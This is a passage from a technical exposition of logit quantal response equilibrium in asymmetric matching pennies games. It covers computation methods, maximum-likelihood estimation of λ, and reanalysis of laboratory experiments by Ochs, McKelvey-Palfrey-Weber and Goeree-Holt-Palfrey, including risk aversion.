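Each round multiplies an error in the guess by roughly this slope. At λ = 1 the slope is −0.41, so each error is less than half the size of the last and has the opposite sign. At λ = 2 it is −1.48, so the errors grow. The slope's absolute value passes 1 at a λ of about 1.66, although the solution is still unique there, and for large λ it is close to 0.45λ² when X = 9.

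The procedure converges if each step covers a small enough fraction w of the distance from p to F(p). With w = 1/2, the search at λ = 2 goes from 0.5 to 0.750, 0.859 and 0.861. Near the solution, w must be less than 2/(1 + |F′(p)|). At λ = 20 the slope F′(p) is about −180, so w must be below about 0.011, and bisection is much quicker.

Zhuang, Di and Wu (2013), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, treat the full-step procedure as a theory of behaviour as well as a method of computation. The two players respond in turn, the logit equilibria are the points at which nothing changes, and an equilibrium is stable if the process ends up there. They propose that only stable equilibria should count as predictions, which would also limit a researcher's choice of λ. In the X = 9 game, their criterion would exclude every λ above 1.66, and with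 it every prediction in which Column plays Left less than about 22 per cent of the time, including those close to the Nash equilibrium.

Excluding the equilibrium at high precision depends on an assumption about how fast players adjust. In repeated substitution, a player at each turn replaces the old probabilities entirely with the response to the opponent's latest ones. In the learning process that Hofbauer and Hopkins studied, players change their frequencies gradually, and they reach the logit equilibrium of this game at every λ. Real players who see a few dozen rounds are unlikely to follow either process exactly, so the instability of repeated substitution is weak evidence against the equilibrium at high precision.

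### Following the path from λ = 0

Bisection works because matching pennies reduces to one equation in one unknown. Games with more actions or more players have more than one unknown, so bisection doesn't apply. The usual method starts at λ = 0, where the equilibrium is known, and follows the equilibrium as λ rises. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005) showed how to do this efficiently.

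Each step uses a predictor, which estimates the next point by extending the path in a straight line, and a corrector, which moves the estimate back onto the path. For X = 9, the first step starts at λ = 0, where both players' log-odds are zero. Row's log-odds initially grow at a rate of 4, which is Up's advantage, and Column's at a rate of 0, because Right has no advantage yet. At λ = 0.1 the predictor therefore gives log-odds of 0.4 for Row and 0 for Column, or p = 0.5987 and q = 0.5. These values satisfy Row's equation but not Column's, which requires log-odds of −0.0197 when p = 0.5987.

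The corrector uses Newton's method, which replaces the equations with their straight-line approximations at the estimated point and solves those. One round gives p = 0.5975 and q = 0.4951, which satisfy both equations with an error below 0.00001. The next predictor starts from these values. Newton's method uses the slope of each response as well as its value, so a steep response curve doesn't cause the overshooting seen in repeated substitution, which uses only the value.

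*Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter by James Bland with R code, recommends working with the logarithms of the probabilities, because a straight-line step in the probabilities can go below zero or above one. When the corrector needs many rounds, Bland's program shortens the next step because the predictor went too far, and it can lengthen the next step when the corrector needs few.

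Gambit, a free software package for game theory, uses the same method. Its documentation page *Quantal response equilibria* applies it to Ochs's game with X = 4, using McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs. The program starts with both players at one half and computes 193 points on the way to the Nash equilibrium, where p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. The sixth point is p = 0.518 and q = 0.498, so Row again moves away from one half first. The last point has q = 0.199986, but q is above 0.2 in every exact logit equilibrium at a finite λ, so the difference is numerical error.

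By default, Gambit takes a first step of length 0.03 and changes the length by at most ten per cent from one step to the next. The length includes changes in the probabilities as well as in λ, so λ rises only a little per step where the probabilities are changing quickly. This also lets Gambit follow paths along which λ sometimes falls, as can happen in games with several equilibria. The program stops when neither player could gain more than a hundred-millionth of the game's payoff range by switching. Users can also request the equilibrium at a particular λ instead of the whole path.

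The method works in much larger games. Bland and Turocy report that their code traces the path for a two-bidder auction, with 50 possible values for the object and 100 possible bids for each, in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. Most of the computing time in large games goes into calculating expected payoffs, because every action has a positive probability at a finite λ, so the program has to consider every combination of actions.

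### Payoff units and the value of λ

For Ochs's game, Gambit reports these equilibria:

| λ | p = Pr(Up) | q = Pr(Left) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.314 |

Row's probability peaks at about 0.62 with McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs, but at 0.73 in the X = 4 game with a smaller prize of 1 for both players. Both calculations are correct, and the Nash equilibrium is the same in both. The peaks differ because the rescaling multiplies Row's payoffs by 0.2785 and Column's by 1.1141, four times as much. Row's prizes become 1.1141 and 0.2785, and both of Column's become 1.1141.

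The logit response depends on payoffs only through λ(π₁ − π₂), so multiplying one player's payoffs by k has the same effect as multiplying that player's λ by k. At λ = 1 in Gambit's version, Row therefore plays as if λ were 0.28 in the plain game, and Column plays as if it were 1.11.

Multiplying both players' payoffs by the same positive factor only moves the equilibrium along the same curve of (p, q) pairs. Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the curve, so it can change the model's predictions even after a researcher refits λ. Comparing λ between two games therefore requires measuring both players' payoffs in the same unit in both games.

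The effect of the scale also depends on whose payoffs change. For X = 9, Row's probability of Up is:

| Payoffs | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Row's four times as large | 0.996 | 0.715 |
| Column's four times as large | 0.722 | 0.554 |
| Both four times as large | 0.861 | 0.555 |

At λ = 5, quadrupling Row's payoffs barely changes p, but quadrupling Column's payoffs brings p most of the way back to 0.5. Row is precise enough to respond to small payoff differences, so p depends mainly on how often Row must play Up before Column will avoid Left. At λ = 0.5, Row's payoffs matter more, because Row plays Down fairly often even though Up pays much more. Nash equilibrium predicts p = 0.5 in all eight cases, which is why McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber later varied the scale of payoffs in the laboratory.

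## Repeated-play experiments: Ochs 1995 and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber 2000

When X rises, Row's probability of playing Up stays at one half in the Nash equilibrium but increases in every logit equilibrium with a finite, positive λ. Jack Ochs tested the Nash prediction in *Games with Unique Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (1995), and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran further experiments in 2000 that also varied the scale of the payoffs. In both studies, people played the same game dozens of times, so they could learn how their opponents usually played.

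### Ochs's experiment

Ochs recruited sixteen people for each of three games, with X at 1, 4 and 9. Eight played Row and eight played Column throughout, and Ochs matched them at random in each of 56 to 64 rounds. In each round, players decided how to mix their two actions rather than choosing one.

Players won lottery tickets, and each ticket raised their chance of a cash prize. Someone who maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point of that chance equally, so in theory the tickets make even a cautious person neutral towards risk. Ochs set the cash prizes so that Row and Column players could expect similar earnings, which made a ticket worth less to Row than to Column when X was large.

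When X = 1, the players chose each action about half the time, as both theories predict. The table shows the other two games, along with a logit fit from Beggs (2021), *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*.

| | Nash | Observed | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 4:** Pr(Up) | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.617 |
| **X = 4:** Pr(Left) | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.312 |
| **X = 9:** Pr(Up) | 0.500 | 0.595 | 0.651 |
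| **X = 9:** Pr(Left) | 0.100 | 0.258 | 0.265 |

Row players chose Up more often as X rose, and Column players chose Left much more often than in the Nash equilibrium. The logit model predicts the direction of both effects and comes within three percentage points of Column's choices, but it overstates how often Row chose Up. Row chose Up 54% of the time at X = 4 and about 60% at X = 9, while the model predicts 62% and 65%.

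Goeree and colleagues found the same overprediction with a risk-neutral logit fit that had a noise parameter of µ = 0.66 (λ ≈ 1.5). Beggs's λ of 3.04 isn't directly comparable, because Beggs measures each player's payoffs as a fraction of that player's largest prize. Goeree and colleagues suggest that Row players valued the large prize at less than its face value because of risk aversion, which the tickets may have failed to remove.

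The averages hide some movement during the session. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's original estimates for the X = 4 game, using their rescaled payoffs:

| Rounds | Pr(Up) | Pr(Left) | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.31 |
| 49 onwards | 0.455 | 0.285 | infinite |

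If experience made people more precise, λ should rise over time, and in this table it more or less does. But the last estimate is weak evidence that precision grew. Row players chose Up less than half the time in the final block, which no logit equilibrium of this game allows, so the closest the model can come is the Nash equilibrium at infinite λ. In fact, both Row and Column players chose the option with the lower average payoff more often than not. Column players chose Left 28.5 per cent of the time, so Up paid Row 1.14 on average and Down 0.715, but Row players chose Down 54.5 per cent of the time. That made Left the better choice for Column, who chose Right 71.5 per cent of the time.

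Turocy also estimated λ by a quicker method that doesn't require solving for an equilibrium. It calculates expected payoffs from the observed frequencies, then finds the λ at which the logit response to those payoffs best matches the choices. For the final block this method gives λ = 0, because both sides more often chose the action with the lower expected payoff. The equilibrium method gives an infinite λ for the same choices.

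Even when players follow the model exactly, a short experiment gives an imprecise estimate of λ. Turocy simulated 50 rounds between two logit players with a true λ of 1.5 and repeated the simulation 100 times. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and only half fell between 1.05 and 1.88. The quicker method's estimates averaged 1.35.

The number of independent choices in Ochs's data is also open to question. For the first block, Turocy calculated a log-likelihood of −2796 and could not reconcile it with the −1747 that McKelvey and Palfrey had published. A difference in counting would explain the gap. Turocy entered 2,048 choices per role, and 1,280 choices with the same frequencies give −1747.6. Eight Row players make 128 decisions in 16 rounds, so the published figure corresponds to counting each decision as ten choices. This does not affect the estimated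 λ, but it makes the standard error about three times smaller than counting each decision once.

### Games A to D

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber published *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior...* in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in 2000. Their experiment used four games with prizes in cents. Game A has X = 9 and a smaller prize of 10 cents. Compared with Game A, Game B multiplies Column's prizes by four, Game C multiplies both players' prizes by four, and Game D reduces X to 4.

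| Game | Row's prizes (Up–Left, Down–Right) | Column's prize | Choices per role | Pr(Up) | Pr(Left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 1,800 | 0.643 | 0.241 |
| B | 90¢, 10¢ | 40¢ | 1,200 | 0.630 | 0.244 |
| C | 360¢, 40¢ | 40¢ | 1,200 | 0.594 | 0.257 |
| D | 40¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 600 | 0.550 | 0.328 |

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran eight sessions, each with 12 students at Caltech. In each session, the students were randomly matched and played 50 rounds of one game, then 50 of another. Another session used the same two games in the opposite order.

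The Nash equilibrium is p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 in Games A, B and C, and p = 0.5 and q = 0.2 in Game D. Goeree and colleagues list 16 session averages, two for each session, which can be checked against the logit equilibrium's bounds for p and q without estimating λ. In all 16, Left was played more often than in the Nash equilibrium but less than half the time. Up was played more than half the time in 15 of them, and the exception was a session of Game D, at 0.46.

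The own-payoff effect also appears in two sessions where the same people played both Game A (X = 9) and Game D (X = 4). They chose Up less often in Game D, with the frequency falling from 0.64 to 0.46 in one session and from 0.68 to 0.64 in the other. They chose Left more often in Game D in both sessions, as the logit model predicts.

### Estimating λ from Game A

The published frequencies for Game A correspond to 1,157 choices of Up and 643 of Down, and 433 of Left and 1,367 of Right. For each candidate λ, we solve for the equilibrium and use its probabilities and these counts to compute the log-likelihood. Payoffs are measured in dimes because the smaller prize is 10 cents.

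At λ = 5, the equilibrium has p = 0.702 and q = 0.117. The score is

1157 ln(0.702) + 643 ln(0.298) + 433 ln(0.117) + 1367 ln(0.883),

which is −409.4 − 778.5 − 928.5 − 170.3 = −2286.7 before rounding the probabilities. A search repeats this for other values of λ, solving a new equilibrium each time, and keeps the one with the score closest to zero.

| λ per dime | p | q | Row's part | Column's part | Total |
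|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin-flipping) | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1248 | −1248 | −2495 |
| 0.21 | 0.690 | 0.480 | −1182 | −1212 | −2394 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | −1571 | −1016 | −2587 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 | −1441 | −1007 | −2448 |
| 5.38 | 0.690 | 0.115 | −1182 | −1104 | −2286 |
| 20 | 0.555 | 0.101 | −1202 | −1138 | −2340 |
| Infinity (Nash) | 0.500 | 0.100 | −1248 | −1141 | −2389 |

The best value is λ = 5.38, with a log-likelihood of −2286.1, against −2388.7 for the Nash equilibrium and −2495.3 for coin-flipping.

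Row's choices alone could not have identified this value of λ. As λ rises, p goes up to about 0.90 and then comes back down, so two values of λ can predict the same p. The observed frequency of Up, 0.643, is the equilibrium prediction both at λ = 0.15 and at λ = 7.4. In the table, λ = 0.21 and λ = 5.38 predict the same p, so Row's part of the score is the same for both. Column's choices distinguish them because q falls steadily with λ, from 0.480 at λ = 0.21 to 0.115 at λ = 5.38. The observed frequency of Left, 0.241, is far closer to 0.115 in likelihood terms.

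The double passage also gives the total score two peaks, one at λ = 0.21 and another, 108 points higher, at λ = 5.38. Between the peaks, the logit model does worse than coin-flipping. At λ = 1 it predicts that Row will play Down about one time in ten, but Row players did so more than one time in three.

The log-likelihood of the observed choices is 102.6 higher under the fitted logit equilibrium than under Nash equilibrium, which makes them more than 10⁴⁴ times as probable under logit. This ratio assumes 3,600 independent choices. The choices came from 72 students who each chose 50 times and probably reacted to earlier rounds, so the evidence is weaker than the ratio implies, though logit still fits much better.

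A model that predicted the observed frequencies exactly would score −2166.3, so the logit equilibrium achieves a little less than half of the possible improvement over Nash. Its predicted p of 0.690 is 5 percentage points too high, and its predicted q of 0.115 is 13 percentage points too low.

### What happened when payoffs changed scale

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found that the logit model correctly predicted the direction of nine of the twelve observed differences. But none of its four predictions about payoff scale received statistically significant support.

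The clearest of these predictions is that Row should play Up closer to half the time in Game B than in Game A, because Game B quadruples Column's prizes, which is equivalent to quadrupling Column's λ. Beggs fitted a single λ of 4.43 per dime to all four games. At that value, the frequency of Up should fall from 0.723 in Game A to 0.560 in Game B. The observed frequency fell from 0.643 to 0.630. In the two sessions that included both games, Up was 11 percentage points lower in Game B in one and 3 points higher in the other.

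Games B and C differ only in the scale of Row's prizes, and at λ = 4.43 the model predicts a difference in Up of 0.2 percentage points between them. That is too small to detect with 1,200 choices per game, so the lack of a significant difference is little evidence for or against the model. The absence of the predicted 16-point drop between A and B, however, is evidence against a common λ.

With one λ for all four games, the total log-likelihood is −6287.6. Fitting a separate λ to each game raises it to about −6186, with estimates near 5.4 for A, 0.8 for B, 2.0 for C and 7.5 for D. The games are very similar and the players came from the same student body, so it is hard to see why λ should vary ninefold. Some researchers have argued that λ need not carry over between games because people may see them differently, but Beggs finds this reasonable only for very different games. Beggs's tests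 reject a constant λ across Games A to D, but not across Ochs's two asymmetric games.

### The precision each player's choices imply

Dividing the log-odds of a player's observed choices by the average payoff difference between the two actions gives the precision that those choices imply.

In Game A, Column players chose Left with frequency 0.241, so Up paid Row players an average of 9 × 0.241 = 2.17 dimes and Down paid 0.76, a difference of 1.41. Row players chose Up with log-odds of ln(0.643/0.357) = 0.588, which gives λ = 0.588/1.41 = 0.42. Right paid Column players an average of 0.643 dimes and Left paid 0.357, a difference of 0.286. Column players chose Right with log-odds of ln(0.759/0.241) = 1.147, which gives λ = 1.147/0.286 = 4.0. Column players therefore responded about ten times as strongly as Row players to a given difference in payoff.

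The same calculation for each game gives:

| Game | Up's advantage for Row | Row's implied λ | Right's advantage for Column | Column's implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.1¢ | 0.42 | 2.9¢ | 4.0 |
| B | 14.4¢ | 0.37 | 10.4¢ | 1.1 |
| C | 62.8¢ | 0.06 | 7.5¢ | 1.4 |
| D | 6.4¢ | 0.31 | 1.0¢ | 7.2 |

Row's implied precision is lower than Column's in every game, by a factor of 3 to 23. In Game C, Row players gave up an average of 63 cents each time they played Down, yet they played it 41 per cent of the time. In Game D, Column players chose Right two times in three for an advantage of one cent.

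The table also shows that the scale predictions failed. When Column's prizes quadrupled between A and B, Column's choices stayed almost the same, and the implied λ fell to about a quarter. When Row's prizes quadrupled between B and C, Row's implied λ fell to about a sixth. Players seem to have responded to the relative sizes of the prizes and much less to their absolute sizes. A logit model with money payoffs and a fixed λ can't reproduce this.

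The maximum-likelihood λ for Game A, 5.38, is higher than either player's implied value because the equilibrium method calculates payoffs from its own predicted frequencies. At λ = 5.38 it predicts that Left is rare, which cuts Up's predicted advantage from 1.41 dimes to 0.15, so even a very precise Row player would choose Up only 69 per cent of the time. The quicker method, which uses observed payoffs, gives 0.56 for the same choices when both roles share one λ. If the model were correct, the two methods should nearly agree with 1,800 choices per role, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost ten.

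### The noisy Nash model

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also fitted a rival with one parameter, the noisy Nash model. A player uses the Nash probabilities with chance γ and flips a coin otherwise, so

p = 1/2 and q = γ/(X + 1) + (1 − γ)/2.

Row's probability is one half in both cases, so γ changes only Column's. In Game A, γ = 0.65 makes q equal to the observed 0.241, but the model's prediction for Row is still off by 14 percentage points.

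The observed frequencies give the following log-likelihoods when each model has its own best parameter in each game:

| Game | Logit | Noisy Nash | Exact frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2286 | −2241 | −2166 |
| B | −1478 | −1499 | −1458 |
| C | −1605 | −1516 | −1494 |
| D | −817 | −796 | −793 |

Noisy Nash fits better in three of the four games. The logit equilibrium fits better in Game B, where Column's larger prizes have the same effect as giving Column four times Row's precision. This is close to the ratio implied by the choices in that game, where Column's λ is about three times Row's. In the other games both players' prizes are on the same scale, so a common λ makes them equally responsive.

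It is embarrassing for the logit model to fit worse than the noisy Nash model, which has Row playing Up half the time at every X. People didn't do that in either study, and that departure is what made the experiments interesting. The noisy Nash model fits better because a probability of 0.5 is never very wrong when the truth is between 0.55 and 0.64, and because its parameter can fit Column's choices without affecting Row's. In the logit equilibrium, any change to q also changes p. Whatever its score, the noisy Nash model doesn't help predict how Row's choices change when X rises.

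The noisy Nash model also does not describe players who respond to each other. If 35 per cent of Column's choices are coin flips, Column plays Left much more than 10 per cent of the time, and Row would choose Up whenever Row calculated correctly.

### Players with different precision

The model so far assumes that every player has the same λ. To improve it, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let λ vary from person to person, and the resulting model fits better than noisy Nash in all four games.

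Averaging over people can improve the fit because the logit equilibria lie on a curve, and an average of several points on the curve can lie off it. In Game A, suppose 32 per cent of people have λ = 0, and so choose each action half the time, while the other 68 per cent have λ = 5. If each type plays its own equilibrium probabilities, the average frequency of Up is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.702 = 0.637, and that of Left is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.117 = 0.240. The observed frequencies were 0.643 and 0.241, and no single λ comes close to both.

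This example depends on an assumption about beliefs. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) point out in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* that each player in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's version thinks everyone else has the same λ as they do. A Row player with λ = 5 therefore expects Left 12 per cent of the time, but it actually comes up 24 per cent of the time. If that player knew the true frequency, they would expect Up to earn 1.41 dimes more than Down and would choose it 99.9 per cent of the time. The mistake might last a few rounds, but it is less plausible after 50, when the player has seen about twice as many Lefts as expected.

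Rogers and colleagues define another version, heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium, in which people differ in λ but know the true distribution of types, so their beliefs about their opponents' average behaviour are correct. In this version, no distribution of λ can reproduce the frequencies in Games A to D if payoffs are in money and the people in both roles come from the same population. A person with any positive λ chooses the better action more often when its advantage is larger. In Game A, Up's advantage for Row is 14.1 cents and Right's advantage for Column is 2.9 cents, so Up should be more frequent than Right, but Up's frequency was 0.643 and Right's was 0.759.

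The same contradiction occurs in the other three games. In all four, Row players had more to gain from their better action than Column players did, but chose it less often. Right was more frequent than Up in 15 of the 16 session averages and tied with it in the other. So the repair works because it combines different λs with mistaken beliefs. If beliefs are correct, something else must change, such as the value that Row players put on the large prize.

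Differences between people explain part of the gap between the two roles. In *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, Golman (2011) proved that, in symmetric games with two actions, fitting one λ to a population whose members have different ones always gives a value below the population's average. The shortfall grows with the payoff difference. When the difference is tiny, the fitted λ is close to the average. When it is very large, the fitted λ approaches that of the least precise person, who makes nearly all the remaining errors.

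The argument for the bias applies to a single choice between two options with a given payoff difference, so it also applies to each role in matching pennies when beliefs are correct. Suppose half the players have λ = 1 and half have λ = 9, so the average λ is 5. With Column's advantage of 0.286 dimes, the two groups choose the better action 57 and 93 per cent of the time, an average of 75 per cent, which a single λ of 3.8 would also give. With Row's advantage of 1.41 dimes, they choose it 80 and almost 100 per cent of the time, an average of 90 per cent, which a single λ of 1.6 would give. The same mix of players would therefore look more than twice as precise in Column's role as in Row's.

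The bias has a limit, however. Row can't choose the better action less often than Column does, so if Column's implied λ in Game A is 4.0, Row's must be at least 1.147/1.41 = 0.81. Row's actual implied λ was 0.42.

Golman also proves that a λ fitted in one game may be useless for predicting behaviour in another, even if no individual's λ changes. In the example, one action always pays 1 more than the other, and people choose it 90 per cent of the time. A single λ of ln 9, about 2.2, fits this, and so does an even split between people with λ = 1.5 and 3.8, or between people with λ = 1.39 and 461. If every payoff shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the people with λ = 461 in the last mixture still choose the better action 99 per cent of the time, while the others choose it only slightly more than half the time. The single λ that fits their combined choices rises from about 2.2 to about 108.

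Games with more than two actions have no such exact formula, so Golman simulated 8,013 of them. The fitted λ was below the average λ in 93 per cent of these games and, overall, was 85 per cent as large.

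## The Goeree, Holt and Palfrey study of 2003: noise combined with risk aversion

In Games A to D, Row players had more money to gain from their better action than Column players did, but chose it less often. This could happen if Row players valued a 90-cent prize at less than nine times a 10-cent prize. In their 2003 article, Goeree and colleagues added this possibility to the logit equilibrium through the utility function

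U(x) = x^(1−r),

where x is a money prize and r is the risk-aversion coefficient. At r = 0 the player is risk-neutral and cares only about average earnings. At r = 0.5 utility is the square root of money, so 90 cents is worth three times as much as 10 cents, and a coin toss for a dollar is worth the same as a sure 25 cents. At r = 1 the logarithm replaces the power.

Adding a parameter to a model nearly always improves its fit, so Goeree and colleagues also designed a new game, Game 4, in which noise and risk aversion push choices in different directions.

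### Game 4

The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Each player has a safe action, which pays 200 or 160, and a risky one, which pays 370 or 10. Row's safe action is Up and Column's is Left. This is still a matching-pennies game because no cell suits both players. Row does best at (Down, Left) and Column at (Down, Right).

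Let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row's expected money payoff is 150 − 320q higher from Up than from Down, and Column's is 170 − 320p higher from Right than from Left. Both differences are zero at q = 0.469 and p = 0.531, so in the Nash equilibrium with money payoffs, Pr(Up) and Pr(Right) are both 0.53.

Noise hardly changes this prediction. As µ rises from zero to infinity, the risk-neutral logit equilibrium moves from the Nash point to 50-50 play, and both probabilities stay between 0.49 and 0.54.

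Proposition 1 of the study shows that Pr(Right) is at least one half in any risk-neutral QRE of Game 4, including those with other kinds of noise. If it were less, q would be above one half and Down would pay Row at least 10 cents more than Up, so Row would play Up less than half the time. Right would then pay Column at least 10 cents more than Left, so Column would play Right more than half the time, a contradiction.

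The proof uses only the fact that players choose the better of two actions at least half the time, so it still holds if Row and Column have different precisions. It also holds for McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's version with a different λ for each person, because Pr(Right) is at least one half in every person's equilibrium and therefore on average.

The proposition requires an indifferent player to choose each action half the time. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues explain that the usual assumption about errors guarantees this. If the two payoff shocks are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger, so equal payoffs lead to a 50–50 choice. The proposition would not apply to a player who leaned towards Left regardless of the payoffs.

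### What the players did

Goeree and colleagues ran three sessions at the University of Virginia and three in Pasadena, where the players were students from Caltech and Pasadena City College. Each of the 68 people across the six sessions kept the same role for 10 rounds against randomly matched opponents. The last column of the table shows how much more Right paid than Left on average, given how often Row players in that session chose Up.

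| Session | Players | Pr(Up) | Pr(Left) | Right's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Virginia | 10 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 55¢ |
| 2, Virginia | 12 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 4¢ |
| 3, Virginia | 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 | −9¢ |
| 4, Caltech | 12 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0¢ |
| 5, Pasadena City | 12 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 36¢ |
| 6, Pasadena City | 12 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 32¢ |
| All | 68 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 19¢ |

Column players chose Right 35 per cent of the time overall and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. If Left and Right were equally likely to be the more popular choice in a session, the probability that Left would be more popular in all six would be only 1 in 64.

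In sessions 1, 5 and 6, Column players gave up more than 30 cents on average each time they chose Left, yet they chose it more than half the time. Noise can explain why players sometimes choose the action that pays less, but not why they choose it more than half the time. Risk aversion can explain this, because Left never paid less than 160 cents and Right often paid 10.

### Adding risk aversion

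Raising r shrinks the differences between utilities as well as bending the curve. A fixed µ would then mean noisier choices, which would blur the effect of risk aversion. To avoid this, Goeree and colleagues rescale utility so that 10 cents is always worth 0 and 370 cents is always worth 1:

U(x) = (x^(1−r) − 10^(1−r)) / (370^(1−r) − 10^(1−r)).

At r = 0, the two middle prizes, 160 and 200 cents, have utilities of 0.417 and 0.528. At r = 0.44 these rise to 0.568 and 0.664.

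According to Proposition 2, more risk aversion lowers Pr(Right) in the logit equilibrium. A more risk-averse utility function is a concave function of a less risk-averse one. After rescaling, that concave function maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so it lies above the diagonal in between. Both middle prizes therefore gain utility, which makes each player's safe action (Up for Row, Left for Column) more attractive at any given behaviour of the other. Now suppose Pr(Right) did not fall. Row would play Up more often, because Up is worth more and Right is at least as common as before. Column would then play Left more often, because Left is worth more and Up is more common. Pr(Right) would therefore fall, which contradicts the supposition.

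The proposition doesn't give the direction for Row. Risk aversion makes Up more attractive, but it also makes Column play Left more, and Down pays 370 against Left. At µ = 0.15 this second effect is larger, and Row plays the safe action slightly less often as r rises:

| r | Nash: Pr(Up) and Pr(Right) | Logit: Pr(Up) | Logit: Pr(Right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| 0.31 | 0.420 | 0.482 | 0.408 |
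| 0.44 | 0.372 | 0.472 | 0.353 |
| Observed | | 0.471 | 0.353 |

The best-fitting values are r = 0.44 and µ = 0.15, and they reproduce both observed frequencies. In equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability p = 0.472 and Column plays Left with probability q = 0.647, which can be checked from the expected utilities. Row expects 0.647 × 0.664 + 0.353 × 0.568 = 0.630 from Up and 0.647 from Down. Dividing the difference of −0.017 by µ gives log-odds of −0.11, so Row plays Up with probability 0.472. Column expects 0.472 × 0.568 + 0.528 × 0.664 = 0.619 from Left and 0.528 from Right. Dividing the difference of 0.091 by µ gives log-odds of 0.61, so Column plays Left with probability 0.647.

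### Why neither ingredient is enough alone

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's risk aversion affects only the other player's probabilities. Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, show that in games with payoffs ordered like Row's in Game 4, the opponent must make the riskier action more attractive to keep a risk-averse player indifferent. In Game 4, Column must play Left more often as Row becomes more risk-averse, which raises Row's average earnings. In the Nash equilibrium at r = 0.44, Row would earn about 217 cents per round on average and Column about 204, compared with 179 each under risk neutrality.

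So risk aversion alone can explain why Left was popular. But because the two players face the same four prizes, the Nash equilibrium has Pr(Up) equal to Pr(Right) for any r they share. The observed frequencies were 0.47 for Up and 0.35 for Right, and Up was more common in five of the six sessions.

Log-likelihoods show how much noise and risk aversion each improve the fit. Risk-neutral Nash has a log-likelihood of −480.2. The risk-neutral logit equilibrium fits best at λ = 0, where players choose each action with equal probability, and this gives −471.3. Nash with the best-fitting risk aversion, r of about 0.33, gives −460.7, and the logit equilibrium with risk aversion gives −455.8. Risk aversion therefore improves the fit more than noise does in this game. Beggs reports −480.4 for the risk-neutral logit equilibrium, which would make the gain from adding r about 25 points. But that figure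 comes from an estimate of λ so high that the equilibrium is practically Nash, and the search seems to have missed the better fit at λ = 0. The actual gain is about 16 points, which is still large for one parameter.

A model that predicted the two observed frequencies exactly would also score −455.8. Two parameters can usually match two frequencies, so the perfect fit in Game 4 is little evidence by itself. The stronger test is whether other games give similar values of r and µ.

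### Estimates from three experiments

Goeree and colleagues fitted the same model to Ochs's games and to Games A to D. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | r | µ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs's games (X = 1, 9, 4) | 0.42 (0.06) | 0.010 (0.003) | −2071.9 |
| Game 4 | 0.44 (0.07) | 0.150 (0.060) | −455.8 |
| Games A to D | 0.43 (0.02) | 0.042 (0.004) | −5929.0 |

The three values of r are almost identical. The 2002 working paper, the source of these figures, says that they differ significantly from "one (risk neutrality)", but in its formula risk neutrality is r = 0. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since the estimates are at least six standard errors from zero.

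The published article gives a log-likelihood of −5898.8 for Games A to D. Beggs points out that this can't be right, because even a model that matched every frequency exactly would only reach −5911.4. Beggs estimates −5926.8 and Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, gets −5925.7, both close to the working paper's figure.

Beggs's fitted probabilities show what risk aversion changes in Games A to D. Each cell gives Pr(Up) and then Pr(Left).

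| Game | Observed | Logit, risk-neutral | Logit, r = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643, 0.241 | 0.723, 0.122 | 0.648, 0.262 |
| B | 0.630, 0.244 | 0.560, 0.105 | 0.574, 0.242 |
| C | 0.594, 0.257 | 0.562, 0.101 | 0.578, 0.232 |
| D | 0.550, 0.328 | 0.639, 0.226 | 0.591, 0.346 |

Adding risk aversion improves the fit most for Column's choices, and the improvement comes from Row's risk aversion. At r = 0.43, a 90-cent prize is worth 3.5 times as much to Row as a 10-cent prize. Row is then indifferent when Column plays Left 22 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent that risk neutrality implies. Column players in Games A to C chose Left 24 to 26 per cent of the time. The curvature of Column's own utility matters much less, because Column either wins a fixed prize or gets nothing, so r changes only the scale of that utility. The estimate of r in these games therefore almost entirely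 reflects how Row players valued the large prize.

The same change removes the contradiction between the two roles. In Game A, Up's advantage for Row is 14.1 cents and Right's advantage for Column is 2.9 cents, but in units of the utility of 10 cents they are 0.08 and 0.29. Column now has more to gain, which is consistent with Column choosing the better action more often. The order of the two advantages also reverses in Games B, C and D.

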